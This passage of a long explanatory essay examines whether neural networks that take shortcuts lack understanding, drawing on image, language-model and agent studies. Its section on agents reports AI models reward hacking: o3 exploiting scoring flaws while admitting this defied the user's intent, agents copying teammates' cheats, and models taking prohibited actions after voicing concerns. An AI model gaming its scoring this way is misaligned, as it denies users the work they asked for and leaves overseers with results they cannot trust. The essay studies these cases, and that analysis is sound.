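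Shaib and colleagues also tested models without giving them this training. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of short messages using reworded instructions, it was 69 percent accurate for "in-domain" forms and 36 percent accurate for "cross-domain" ones. But they counted a form as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as cross-domain if it had not. A model will usually do better on reworded versions of prompts it got right, whatever the reason for its earlier mistakes. The gap therefore shows that GPT-4o was sensitive to phrasing, but it is weak evidence that the model associated a form with a subject.

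The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that these models had trained on the relevant data. They also didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The study is a reason to repeat the test on the strongest systems of late 2026, but it isn't evidence of how they would do.

### Removing one shortcut can expose another

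Real data usually contain several shortcuts. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on others. They point out that earlier work had assumed that the training data contained only one shortcut.

Alavi explains how this can happen even to an ideal learner. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cars into two types. The car's shape indicates the correct type in 90 percent of pictures, while the background and a second object each do so in 95 percent. Their log-odds are 2.20, 2.94 and 2.94, which can be added if the features are independent given the label. Developers then make one shortcut useless by randomising it in the training pictures. The table shows the total log-odds of the correct answer when the car's shape indicates the correct type. A negative total means the network answers wrongly.

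| Type of picture | Both shortcuts available | Object randomised in training | Both randomised in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match the label | +8.1 | +5.1 | +2.2 |
| Only the background misleads | +2.2 | −0.7 | +2.2 |
| Only the object misleads | +2.2 | +5.1 | +2.2 |
| Both mislead | −3.7 | −0.7 | +2.2 |

When only the background misleads, the original learner gets the picture right because the object cancels out the background. After developers remove the object's influence, the learner gets the same picture wrong, because it gives the background the same weight as before and nothing compensates for it. The worst case still improves, from −3.7 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, though it can lower the accuracy of other groups.

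In photographs of birds with both a telltale background and a telltale watermark, randomising one cue lowered accuracy on pictures where only the other was misleading. Accuracy fell from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures with only a misleading watermark when Alavi randomised the background, and from 91.9 to 86.2 percent on pictures with only a misleading background when Alavi randomised the watermark. But accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5 percent to 93.4 percent with the background randomised, 85.8 percent with the watermark randomised and 98.2 percent with both randomised. A partial repair can therefore be well worth making, even if it lowers accuracy on some groups.

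The altered pictures also have to match their labels. In another version, 5 percent of the pictures with new backgrounds also had the wrong kind of bird pasted in but kept the old label. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. An automatic editing tool that sometimes damages the object could cause the same problem.

Language models can also switch from a known shortcut to a hidden one. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, added two shortcuts to each of six tasks and trained BERT to avoid only the known one. In the commonsense task, which is to work out whom a pronoun refers to, BERT's answers after ordinary training agreed with the known shortcut 92 percent of the time and with the hidden one 73 percent, where 50 percent would mean no influence. After one repair, which gives less weight to training examples that the known shortcut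 gets right, agreement with the known shortcut fell to 47 percent, but agreement with the hidden one rose to 100 percent. On examples with neither shortcut, BERT's accuracy was 50 percent before the repair and 51 percent after.

Someone who tested only for the known shortcut would have called this repair a success. Two of the three repairs increased agreement with the hidden shortcut on all six tasks. The third repair makes the network less confident on examples that contain the known shortcut. It increased agreement with the hidden shortcut on three tasks and reduced it on the other three.

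Alavi's arithmetic may explain part of BERT's switch to the hidden shortcut. If BERT had learned both shortcuts from the beginning, the known one, which was stronger, would have determined its answer in most cases where the two disagreed. Removing the known shortcut would let the hidden one determine the answer, even if BERT gave it no more weight than before. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from the possibility that BERT learned the hidden shortcut more thoroughly because the known one had become less useful.

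### What a successful repair proves

A successful repair shows that a training method can produce a network that passes the test, but not that the network had the intended rule before the repair, because additional training changes the network. If BERT learns to follow arguments after more training, it may have been unable to follow them before.

If a network improves after only 100 additional training examples, it may be drawing on its earlier training, since 100 examples seem too few to teach a complex ability from nothing. But the number challenge shows that they can be enough to teach a simple rule. One way to check would be to train a network with no earlier training on the same 100 examples. If it improved just as much, the examples were enough to teach the rule. If it didn't, the first network must have learned something useful in its earlier training.

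Adding new training examples also tends to improve scores most on tests that resemble those examples. BERT scored 100 percent on HANS after training on sentences built from the same patterns as the test. When Alavi trained a model on MNLI sentences rewritten in twelve ways, its HANS score rose only from 59.0 to 64.7 percent.

Changing the objective but not the data is a harder test for the rational-learner reading. On Waterbirds, a generative classifier and an ordinary one learned from the same photographs, but the generative classifier was 79.4 percent accurate on the worst group and the ordinary one only 32.2 percent. The photographs must have contained enough evidence about the birds to support a much better rule than the one the ordinary network learned, so its failure can't have come only from the data. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of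 the architecture.

Ravichander and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the known shortcut was the only one. In one task, BERT had to say which of two lists began with the larger number. With the shortcut available, it got 87 percent of the shortcut-free examples right. This rose to 96 percent when the researchers gave less weight to examples where the shortcut gave the right answer, so the shortcut had been keeping BERT from learning the rule as well as it could. In the commonsense task, the same reweighting left accuracy at about 52 percent, close to guessing. The shortcut had hidden BERT's inability to learn that task from those examples.

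The commonsense result supports the skeptic's view of that trained BERT, because the model showed no ability to do the task without the shortcut. The result is weaker evidence about language models in general, since DeBERTa could solve Winograd schemas, which are much like the pronoun problems in this task.

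## Can a system have the intended solution and still take the shortcut?

The strong skeptical conclusion assumes that a system that takes a shortcut has no better rule available. But people sometimes take a shortcut when they do have a better rule. Ferreira's listeners, for example, misunderstood passive sentences even though they knew how the passive works. To find out whether networks can do the same, researchers have looked inside image classifiers that rely on the background, and have asked language models that cheat on a task what the user wanted.

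### Birds without backgrounds

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used the Waterbirds dataset. Only 240 of its 4,795 training photographs show a bird against the wrong background, so the background gives the right label 95 percent of the time. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on several versions of the dataset and tested each resulting network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on birds against plain grey. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of images where it was least accurate.

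| Training images | Hardest group, ordinary backgrounds | Hardest group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row never saw a mismatched bird in training, and it did worse than guessing on the hardest group. But when the scenery was replaced with grey, it got 94 percent right without further training, almost as good as a network trained only on birds against grey. A grey background can't indicate the label, so the network must have recognised the birds. Its low score on the hardest group therefore doesn't show that it had learned only about scenery.

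The network in the last row had no opportunity to learn the background shortcut, yet it scored about the same as the network trained on the standard 95 percent mixture. Its low score was probably due to scenery it had never seen, whereas the other network had learned to treat scenery as evidence. A low score on the hardest group in the ordinary test therefore isn't enough to tell these two causes apart.

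Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for each answer was close to the sum of the scores it gave that answer for the bird alone and for the background alone. The ideal learner adds up its evidence in the same way. When the bird and background pointed to different answers, the bird still affected the network's scores, but the background could outweigh it.

### A new last layer

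If the network already recognises the birds, giving that evidence more weight should be enough to repair it. The early layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a long list of numbers, called features (here, quantities the network computes, which may or may not match anything a person would name). The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. Kirichenko and colleagues changed only this layer:

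1. They trained a network on the original data in the usual way.
2. They threw away its last layer and kept all the others fixed.
3. They collected a smaller set of images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common.
4. They fitted a new last layer to those images, using ordinary logistic regression. They did this ten times with different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

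In a balanced set, the background predicts the correct class half of the time, so its log-odds are ln(0.5/0.5), or zero, and relying on it does not help the new layer. The researchers used the same method on three other datasets. The shortcut feature is gender for hair colour in CelebA, negation words in MNLI, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women in CivilComments. The usual test in the table has the same mixture of groups as the training data.

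| Dataset | Hardest group, before | Hardest group, after | Usual test, before | Usual test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On Waterbirds, the network with the new last layer did slightly better on the hardest group than Group DRO, which scored 91.4 percent. Group DRO is a well-known method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem was in the last layer's weights, not in the features.

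The old weights were wrong only in relation to what the designers wanted. They scored higher than the new ones on the usual test, by almost four points on Waterbirds, so they suited the training data better. Some of that gap may come from fitting the new layer to fewer examples. The background helped because the network didn't recognise every bird. If the bird evidence is right 94 percent of the time, its log-odds are 2.75, slightly below the background's 2.94. An ideal learner with just those two yes-or-no cues would follow the background whenever they disagreed. The actual network did better than that, presumably because some birds are easier to recognise and so count for more. For this network, Waterbirds was a structural conflict, which supports the rational-learner reading. On MNLI the usual score hardly changed, so the shortcut brought almost no benefit.

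The network may have learned about birds from ImageNet, before it saw any Waterbirds images. If so, the result still shows that a system can have a better rule and follow the shortcut, but not that training on shortcut-ridden data can teach the core feature. To test whether it can, the researchers trained smaller networks from scratch on images with two halves, like dominoes. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the shortcut feature. The bottom half, the core feature, showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

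When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks misclassified every image in the hardest mismatched group. Shah and colleagues had found the same extreme reliance on the simple feature. But a new last layer could use the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed digits or clothes, though not when it showed cars and trucks. When the top half matched the label 99 or 95 percent of the time, the new layer could use the bottom half for all three kinds of image. So a network's inner layers can learn a feature that doesn't show in its outputs.

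Retraining only the last layer has limits. Doing so on the repainted ImageNet photographs raised a ResNet-50's preference for shape over texture from 21.4 to only 34.0 percent, whereas a network with all its layers trained on these images reaches 81 percent. Much of the preference for texture must therefore come from earlier layers. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*) tried the method on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the hardest group, but that the network remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

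### Readable and used information

A skeptic can object that training a new last layer shows what information a network holds, but not what it uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) illustrates the difference with an example from human vision. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to tell what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it.

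Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by removing it and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier study by Elazar and colleagues that did this, calling the method "amnesic probing". The study found that how well researchers could read a property from the network was a poor guide to how much the network's behaviour depended on it.

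Another way is patching, in which researchers replace part of a network's internal activity with activity from a different input. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied it to image networks that count objects. These networks keep a separate list of numbers, called a token, for each region of the picture. In the final layer, the researchers could read the count from the tokens for the objects, but replacing those tokens did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens changed the answer, even though the researchers could read little about the count from them.

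This objection is serious for the domino networks that got every image in the hardest group wrong. The evidence that they had learned the bottom half comes almost entirely from fitting a new last layer, so information about the bottom half might have played no part in their original answers. Testing them with the top half covered is also inconclusive because, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out, a blank top half has few white pixels and the network may process it more like a 1 than a 0.

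The objection doesn't work for Waterbirds. The network that scored 94 percent on grey backgrounds still had its original last layer, so it used what it had learned about birds to produce its own answers. It failed on mismatched images because it gave the background too much weight for the designers' purposes.

The retraining also supplies new data, which might have taught the new layer to recognise birds. A last layer can only combine numbers that the earlier layers already compute, but when there are many such numbers, some combination will often predict the label even if the network has learned nothing relevant. For the domino images, the researchers ran an additional baseline and confirmed that the networks had learned something non-trivial about the core feature. For Waterbirds, the grey-background test again avoids the problem because it involved no new training.

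The balanced images certainly added information about which feature the designers wanted. When the background matched every bird in training, nothing in the data favoured the bird over the background. The network could therefore recognise birds and still have no evidence that it was meant to classify images by them. BERT may have been in a similar position on HANS, where it failed despite apparently having much of the grammatical information it needed. To find a system that takes a shortcut despite having information about what its users intend, we have to look at models that people can instruct in words.

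### Agents that exploit the scoring

A language-model agent receives a task in writing and works on it in many steps, often by writing and running programs. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some agents get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming.

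The boat-racing network also exploited its scoring, but it had no general knowledge of boats or races, so it couldn't have known that it was missing the point. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, contrasts it with OpenAI's model o3 in a June 2025 post, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The post reports that o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7 percent of runs on one collection of tasks. On a second collection, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30 percent, and on one task o3 eventually did it in every run.

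After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tried adding instructions to a task, such as to solve it in the intended way or not to cheat. These had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs, including 14 of 20 when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR concludes that the models understand what users want but "seem misaligned with the user's goals".

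That is a reasonable interpretation of the case in which o3 said "no" ten times, but it doesn't cover everything METR saw. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted. METR also suggests that a model might regard a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome, and it can't rule out that o3 saw through the story about the scientists. People working on METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. (They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few of them did.)

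A larger study, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, followed in May 2026. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings, including customer service, sales and programming, in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. Every leading model they tested did this at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most often, and two Claude models did it least often.

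Unlike in METR's results, instructions often helped. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting, the exploit rate fell for every model except one whose rate was already low. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the programming settings. In one setting, the models couldn't complete a task because its description was missing. When the instructions said to skip any unsolvable task, the exploit rate there was below 3 percent for every model except Grok, at 7 percent.

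An instruction, like examples in a prompt, doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that behaves as intended after being instructed must already have had the ability to do so. But the instruction may have given the model new information, as the balanced photographs did for the bird classifier, because some models may not have inferred that the user would object to the shortcut. These results are therefore good evidence that the models had the ability, and weaker evidence that they already knew what the user wanted.

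The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences between models mean little, since the 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be chance.

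We can't tell from the published rates whether a model knew what the user wanted. A model with a high rate might misunderstand more tasks, or it might understand them as well as the others and cheat anyway. Some evidence comes from *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Every model tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, but more capable models showed no clear tendency to cheat more or less than others. If cheating came mainly from failing to understand the task, more capable models should do it less. AISI thinks how often a model cheats depends heavily on how its developer trains it.

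### A habit from training or a choice during the task?

The classifier that follows the background and the agent that exploits the scoring both meet a measure of success without doing what someone intended. But training fixes how the classifier weighs a background, and it gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, while an agent can solve a task as intended in one run and exploit the scoring in the next.

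What an agent sees during a task can greatly affect whether it cheats. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the second collection of tasks partly because it could read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks may also have been harder. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of influence on 20,111 agents running on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent did.

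The effect carried over to a different problem. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again when the new problem's record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. Nobody had retrained the agents in between, so the difference must come from what they had read. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", so the label didn't reliably stop them.

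Still, the readiness to exploit a score may itself come from training, and in that respect it resembles an ordinary shortcut. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 tasks, the scoring is flawed in 20 of them, and honest work succeeds half the time. An agent that always works honestly will earn reward about 500 times. One that cheats on the 20 flawed tasks and works honestly on the rest will earn it about 510 times (490 + 20). Doing what scores well and doing what the user wants require the same behaviour in 980 tasks, but in the other 20 cheating earns more reward. The conflict is small but built into the scoring, so a learner that responds to reward should come to favour the score.

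Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have evidence that training contributes to exploits. They compared four pairs of models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and one from after. In every pair, the later model exploited its instructions more often, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in programming settings and 43 percent in the others, and the training had included programming problems. Because they had no access to the leading models' training runs, they couldn't tell how far those models had been rewarded for exploits and how far they had picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits.

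They also tested whether the exploits were deliberate by varying how much the models reasoned before acting. More reasoning should reduce cheating if it is a reflex that reasoning makes a model reconsider, and increase it if cheating results from reasoning. Every model tested this way cheated somewhat more at high effort than at low effort, which favours deliberate cheating, but the difference was often small and went the other way in some settings. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning at all. So agents probably cheat both reflexively and deliberately.

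An agent's exploit therefore differs somewhat from a classifier's shortcut, although training can produce both for the same reason. The rational-learner reading can explain how an agent acquired a tendency to pursue the score. But underspecified data can't excuse the exploit in a particular task, because the user has stated what they want and the agent either misread the instruction or didn't act on it.

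### What a model's own account is worth

The claim that o3 knew its exploits weren't what the user wanted depends on its answers when asked whether a plan fit the user's intention. But o3 could have taken a shortcut there too, answering "no" because the plan contained words that people associate with cheating, which is widely condemned in the text it learned from. The question might also be leading, since people seldom ask it unless they suspect that the plan doesn't fit. A better test would ask the same question about honest plans for the same task. If o3 approved of those and rejected only the exploits, its answers would match what the user wanted. Its answers did at least vary, since it approved of its own exploits on some tasks.

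Even if o3's "no" shows that it could recognise the user's intention, it doesn't show that this judgment was present when o3 made the plan. The answer came afterwards, in response to a question, so it is rather like information read out of a classifier with a new last layer.

The reasoning that models write while they work is more direct evidence. METR and OpenAI examined some of o3's private reasoning and found that o3 discussed the exploits there much as it did in its visible output. AISI saw cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes two patterns among AISI's examples. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway, which clearly looks like acting against its own judgment. Claude Mythos Preview's case is less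 clear, because it recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable.

AISI's overall figures give less support to the idea that models usually know they are breaking the rules. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described them as wrong less than half the time and often said they were allowed, which AISI says might be a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. A denial is no better as evidence than a confession, since a model might have learned to defend whatever it did. So for many of these attempts, nobody can say with confidence whether the model understood the rules.

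We can assess the strong conclusion without settling those cases. It relied on step 4 of the skeptical argument, that a system with understanding would use that understanding to answer. But the bird classifier could tell landbirds from waterbirds and still followed the background when the background was misleading. Some agents could say what the user wanted, or do it when told to, and still exploited the scoring. So taking a shortcut does not by itself show that a system lacks the intended solution.

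These systems had different parts of the intended solution. The classifier had the ability but no knowledge of the designers' purpose. When o3 disavowed its plan, it seems to have known the purpose, but it may not have been able to get a comparable score honestly. The strongest single cases are the models that skipped an unsolvable task as soon as the instructions told them to. They clearly could have skipped it before, though they may not have known that the user would prefer it.

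We accept that people can understand a task without being guided by what they understand. A student who copies from a neighbour knows what an exam is for, and we blame the student for that reason. This counts against a reply a skeptic could make, that understanding a task includes being guided by that understanding, so an agent that ignores the user's purpose hasn't really grasped the task.

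## What evidence would separate the two readings?

A classifier can be able to recognise birds and still rely on the background, so one failure is weak evidence for either reading. Several kinds of test together can provide stronger evidence, though some results count against one reading without supporting the other.

| Test | Skeptical reading predicts | Rational-learner reading predicts | What would count against each | What could mislead |
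|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare reliance on the shortcut with an ideal learner's | Nothing definite, since a system can weigh features correctly without understanding them | About the same reliance | Rational-learner: clearly more reliance after the same examples | The core feature may be harder to extract than researchers assume |
| Count the counterexamples needed to remove the shortcut | Very many, or no number is enough | About as many as an ideal learner needs | Skeptical: a few are enough, but only for a network with earlier training. Rational-learner: the shortcut survives long after an ideal learner would have dropped it | The new examples may teach another simple rule |
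| See whether the repair spreads to cases nobody repaired | It helps only with cases like the added ones | It spreads as far as the added examples rule out other shortcuts | Skeptical: gains on cases that share only the intended rule. Rational-learner: no gains, though no other simple rule fits | Old and new cases may share a surface cue |
| Give an instruction and no training | Little change | The system switches, if it had already learned the intended rule | Skeptical: the instruction is enough. Rational-learner: the system knows what is wanted, can do it and still takes the shortcut | The instruction may give away the answer |
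| Give people the same data and help | People find the intended rule and the system doesn't | People take the shortcut about as often | Skeptical: people who understand the task do no better. Rational-learner: people with the same background knowledge do much better | People have a lifetime of experience, and may be unable to see or remember the shortcut feature |
| Change an internal variable that stands for the intended property | The answer doesn't change as the intended rule requires | Nothing definite, unless training rewarded use of that property | Skeptical: the answer changes as the intended rule requires | The variable may stand for the shortcut feature as well |

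Researchers have run versions of these tests on newer systems, and on tasks where they know the intended rule exactly.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

A physicist who knows the law of gravity can work out the force on a planet from very few measurements. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits could do the same. Their method, the *inductive-bias probe*, gives a trained network a small new task and examines its predictions for cases it wasn't given. If the network has learned the law, those predictions should follow it.

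Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine an orbit in Newton's mechanics. They retrained a copy of the network on each dataset and compared its answers with those of an "oracle" that received these quantities directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

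They also retrained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. To find the law behind the network's predictions, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and in three of them the force didn't depend on distance at all. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law all five times.

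The oracle had a large advantage, though, because the network could not infer a planet's mass from the positions. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force values from every test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the network still didn't find the law.

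Networks trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello chose a legal one more than 99 percent of the time. But when they learned new tasks that depended on the board, they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. The rational-learner reading explains this well, since a network can predict legal moves without telling such boards apart. However, the networks had kept some other information about the board. A transformer trained on Othello games could learn to judge which player had more discs with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from random settings.

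Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure with gravity largely on how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and assigned each bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of position from the codes had an R² of 0.86, which is a poor basis for computing a distance and a worse one for computing a force that depends on the distance squared.

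Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates and varied how many past positions the network could see. Newton's method needs only two, because over a short time step

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration depends on where the planet is now. In a network that saw two positions, they could read the force almost exactly (R² of 0.999). In one that saw 100, they could read the force less well (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly (0.998). That network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse and continue it, which is closer to how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton.

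The ellipse-fitting network also predicted positions more accurately. So when a network trained on orbits doesn't learn the law of gravity, it may have found a better solution to the task it was given. It would still fail where orbits aren't ellipses, for example near a second star. Liu and colleagues used simpler solar systems, in which the sun always had the same mass. Also, the inductive-bias probe requires a network to use the force in a new task, and being able to read the force from the network doesn't show that it would.

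Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten force values from each of five solar systems, and asked for the missing values. Most answers were poor. All three models can surely state Newton's law, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Including that fact would help show whether the models couldn't apply the law or just didn't recognise that it applied.

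### Right answers from unintended rules

If a model can write, researchers can also ask it to state the rule it used. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

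o3 solved 75.6 percent of the puzzles when it received the grids as text and could run programs, and people solved 73 percent. The researchers sorted the stated rules into intended rules, unintended rules that fitted the examples, and rules that didn't fit. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. That rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

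About 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. Ying and colleagues call a system *human-level* if it scores as well as people, and *human-like* if it also resembles them in its errors and uncertainty. On these puzzles o3 was human-level, but its rules were less like people's than you would expect from its score.

The difference from people may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers couldn't classify another 19 percent of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26 percent. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models read grids of digits, so only the models could sort colours by their number codes. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they saw digits, but reply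 that they are disputing whether a high score shows humanlike reasoning, and their results support the weak conclusion that it doesn't necessarily do so.

A shortcut is weaker evidence of missing understanding when it fits all the examples, because a model that picks it hasn't made a mistake about the evidence. In tasks where digits stand for colours, telling the models this, and that the digits have no meaningful order, would be a simple way to test whether they could use the intended rule instead.

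A model's stated rule is also imperfect evidence of how it reached its answer. In over 90 percent of the cases the researchers checked, the stated rule would produce the model's grid, but the model could have invented the rule afterwards to fit the grid. The type of rule also often changed between attempts. When each model attempted 48 puzzles three times, its rules fell into the same category all three times for only a little over half of the puzzles that could be compared.

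When the models received the puzzles as pictures, their scores fell much further than the quality of the rules they stated. Gemini produced the right grid for 5.8 percent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 23.5 percent. It had apparently found the rule for many puzzles but couldn't apply it.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, created 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. It may often have found a rule that was only partly right. But a model that knew the right rule and had a 10 percent chance of error on each grid would solve all ten only 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so we can't tell from these results how often the model's rule was wrong.

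A small network trained from scratch on the puzzles' examples got 17.6 percent of the test grids right when it had three examples per puzzle. With 24, it got 77.4 percent right, more than any of the large models had achieved with three. The architecture could therefore learn most of these rules, and a shortage of examples explains much of its earlier failure.

### Tests designed for people

A short exam can measure a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, and who will make the same mistake in every haiku. A few well-chosen questions can rule out all the misunderstandings that people actually have. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a *keystone*.

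A machine might misunderstand haiku in ways that no person does. It could then answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. This is called *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages. A test that people need understanding to pass may therefore not require understanding from a machine, which challenges both the enthusiasts' claims and the first step of the skeptics' reasoning. The argument also supports the weak conclusion without requiring anyone to find a particular shortcut.

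Seven language models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of their definitions were correct. When they then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they misjudged whether something was an example about 27 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They failed about 40 percent of the time when asked to write or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

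People might fail some of these tasks too. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but examples don't show how often people make such mistakes. The mathematicians who did badly on Wason's card problem could surely define "if", so this kind of failure isn't unique to machines.

In a second experiment, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded their own answers. Wrong or inconsistent grades gave a rate of 0.62, on a scale where 1 is no better than chance. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on Potemkin understanding, because any disagreement means that either the answer or the grade was wrong. But the rate is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every error comes from a misunderstanding, and even teachers who know their subject sometimes mark a right answer wrong.

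*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026) applied the idea to grid puzzles, where a program can check the answers. A model had to use each puzzle's rule in five ways: write a program for it, recognise valid examples, create an example, correct a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 percent of the ordinary puzzles. Those three models and two others passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 percent of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, the figure was 1 to 8 percent.

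Some of this drop is expected because a model must succeed at all five uses of a puzzle. A model that succeeded at each use 90 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, would pass all five for only 59 percent of the puzzles. The researchers therefore report what each model would score if its errors were unrelated. Random variation between runs was also considerable. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

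The skeptic's best evidence from this study is that models often contradicted a rule they had written correctly as a program. An ambiguous puzzle can't fully explain that, because the model had found the intended rule at least once. But each use began in a fresh conversation, so the model may have settled on a different rule the next time. Repeating the test after giving the model its own program would show whether it had switched rules or couldn't apply the one it found. The study also has no human scores for the five uses. Two or three team members tried each new puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one of them solved the ordinary version.

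### What success after every change would prove

Passing a few tests might never rule out another shortcut, but *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a theorem about what passing enough of them would prove. An "agent" here is anything that chooses an action based on what it observes, so a classifier choosing a label counts. Its environment consists of variables that affect one another, such as a disease, its symptoms and a treatment. A shift changes some of these variables from outside, for example by curing the disease in half of the patients.

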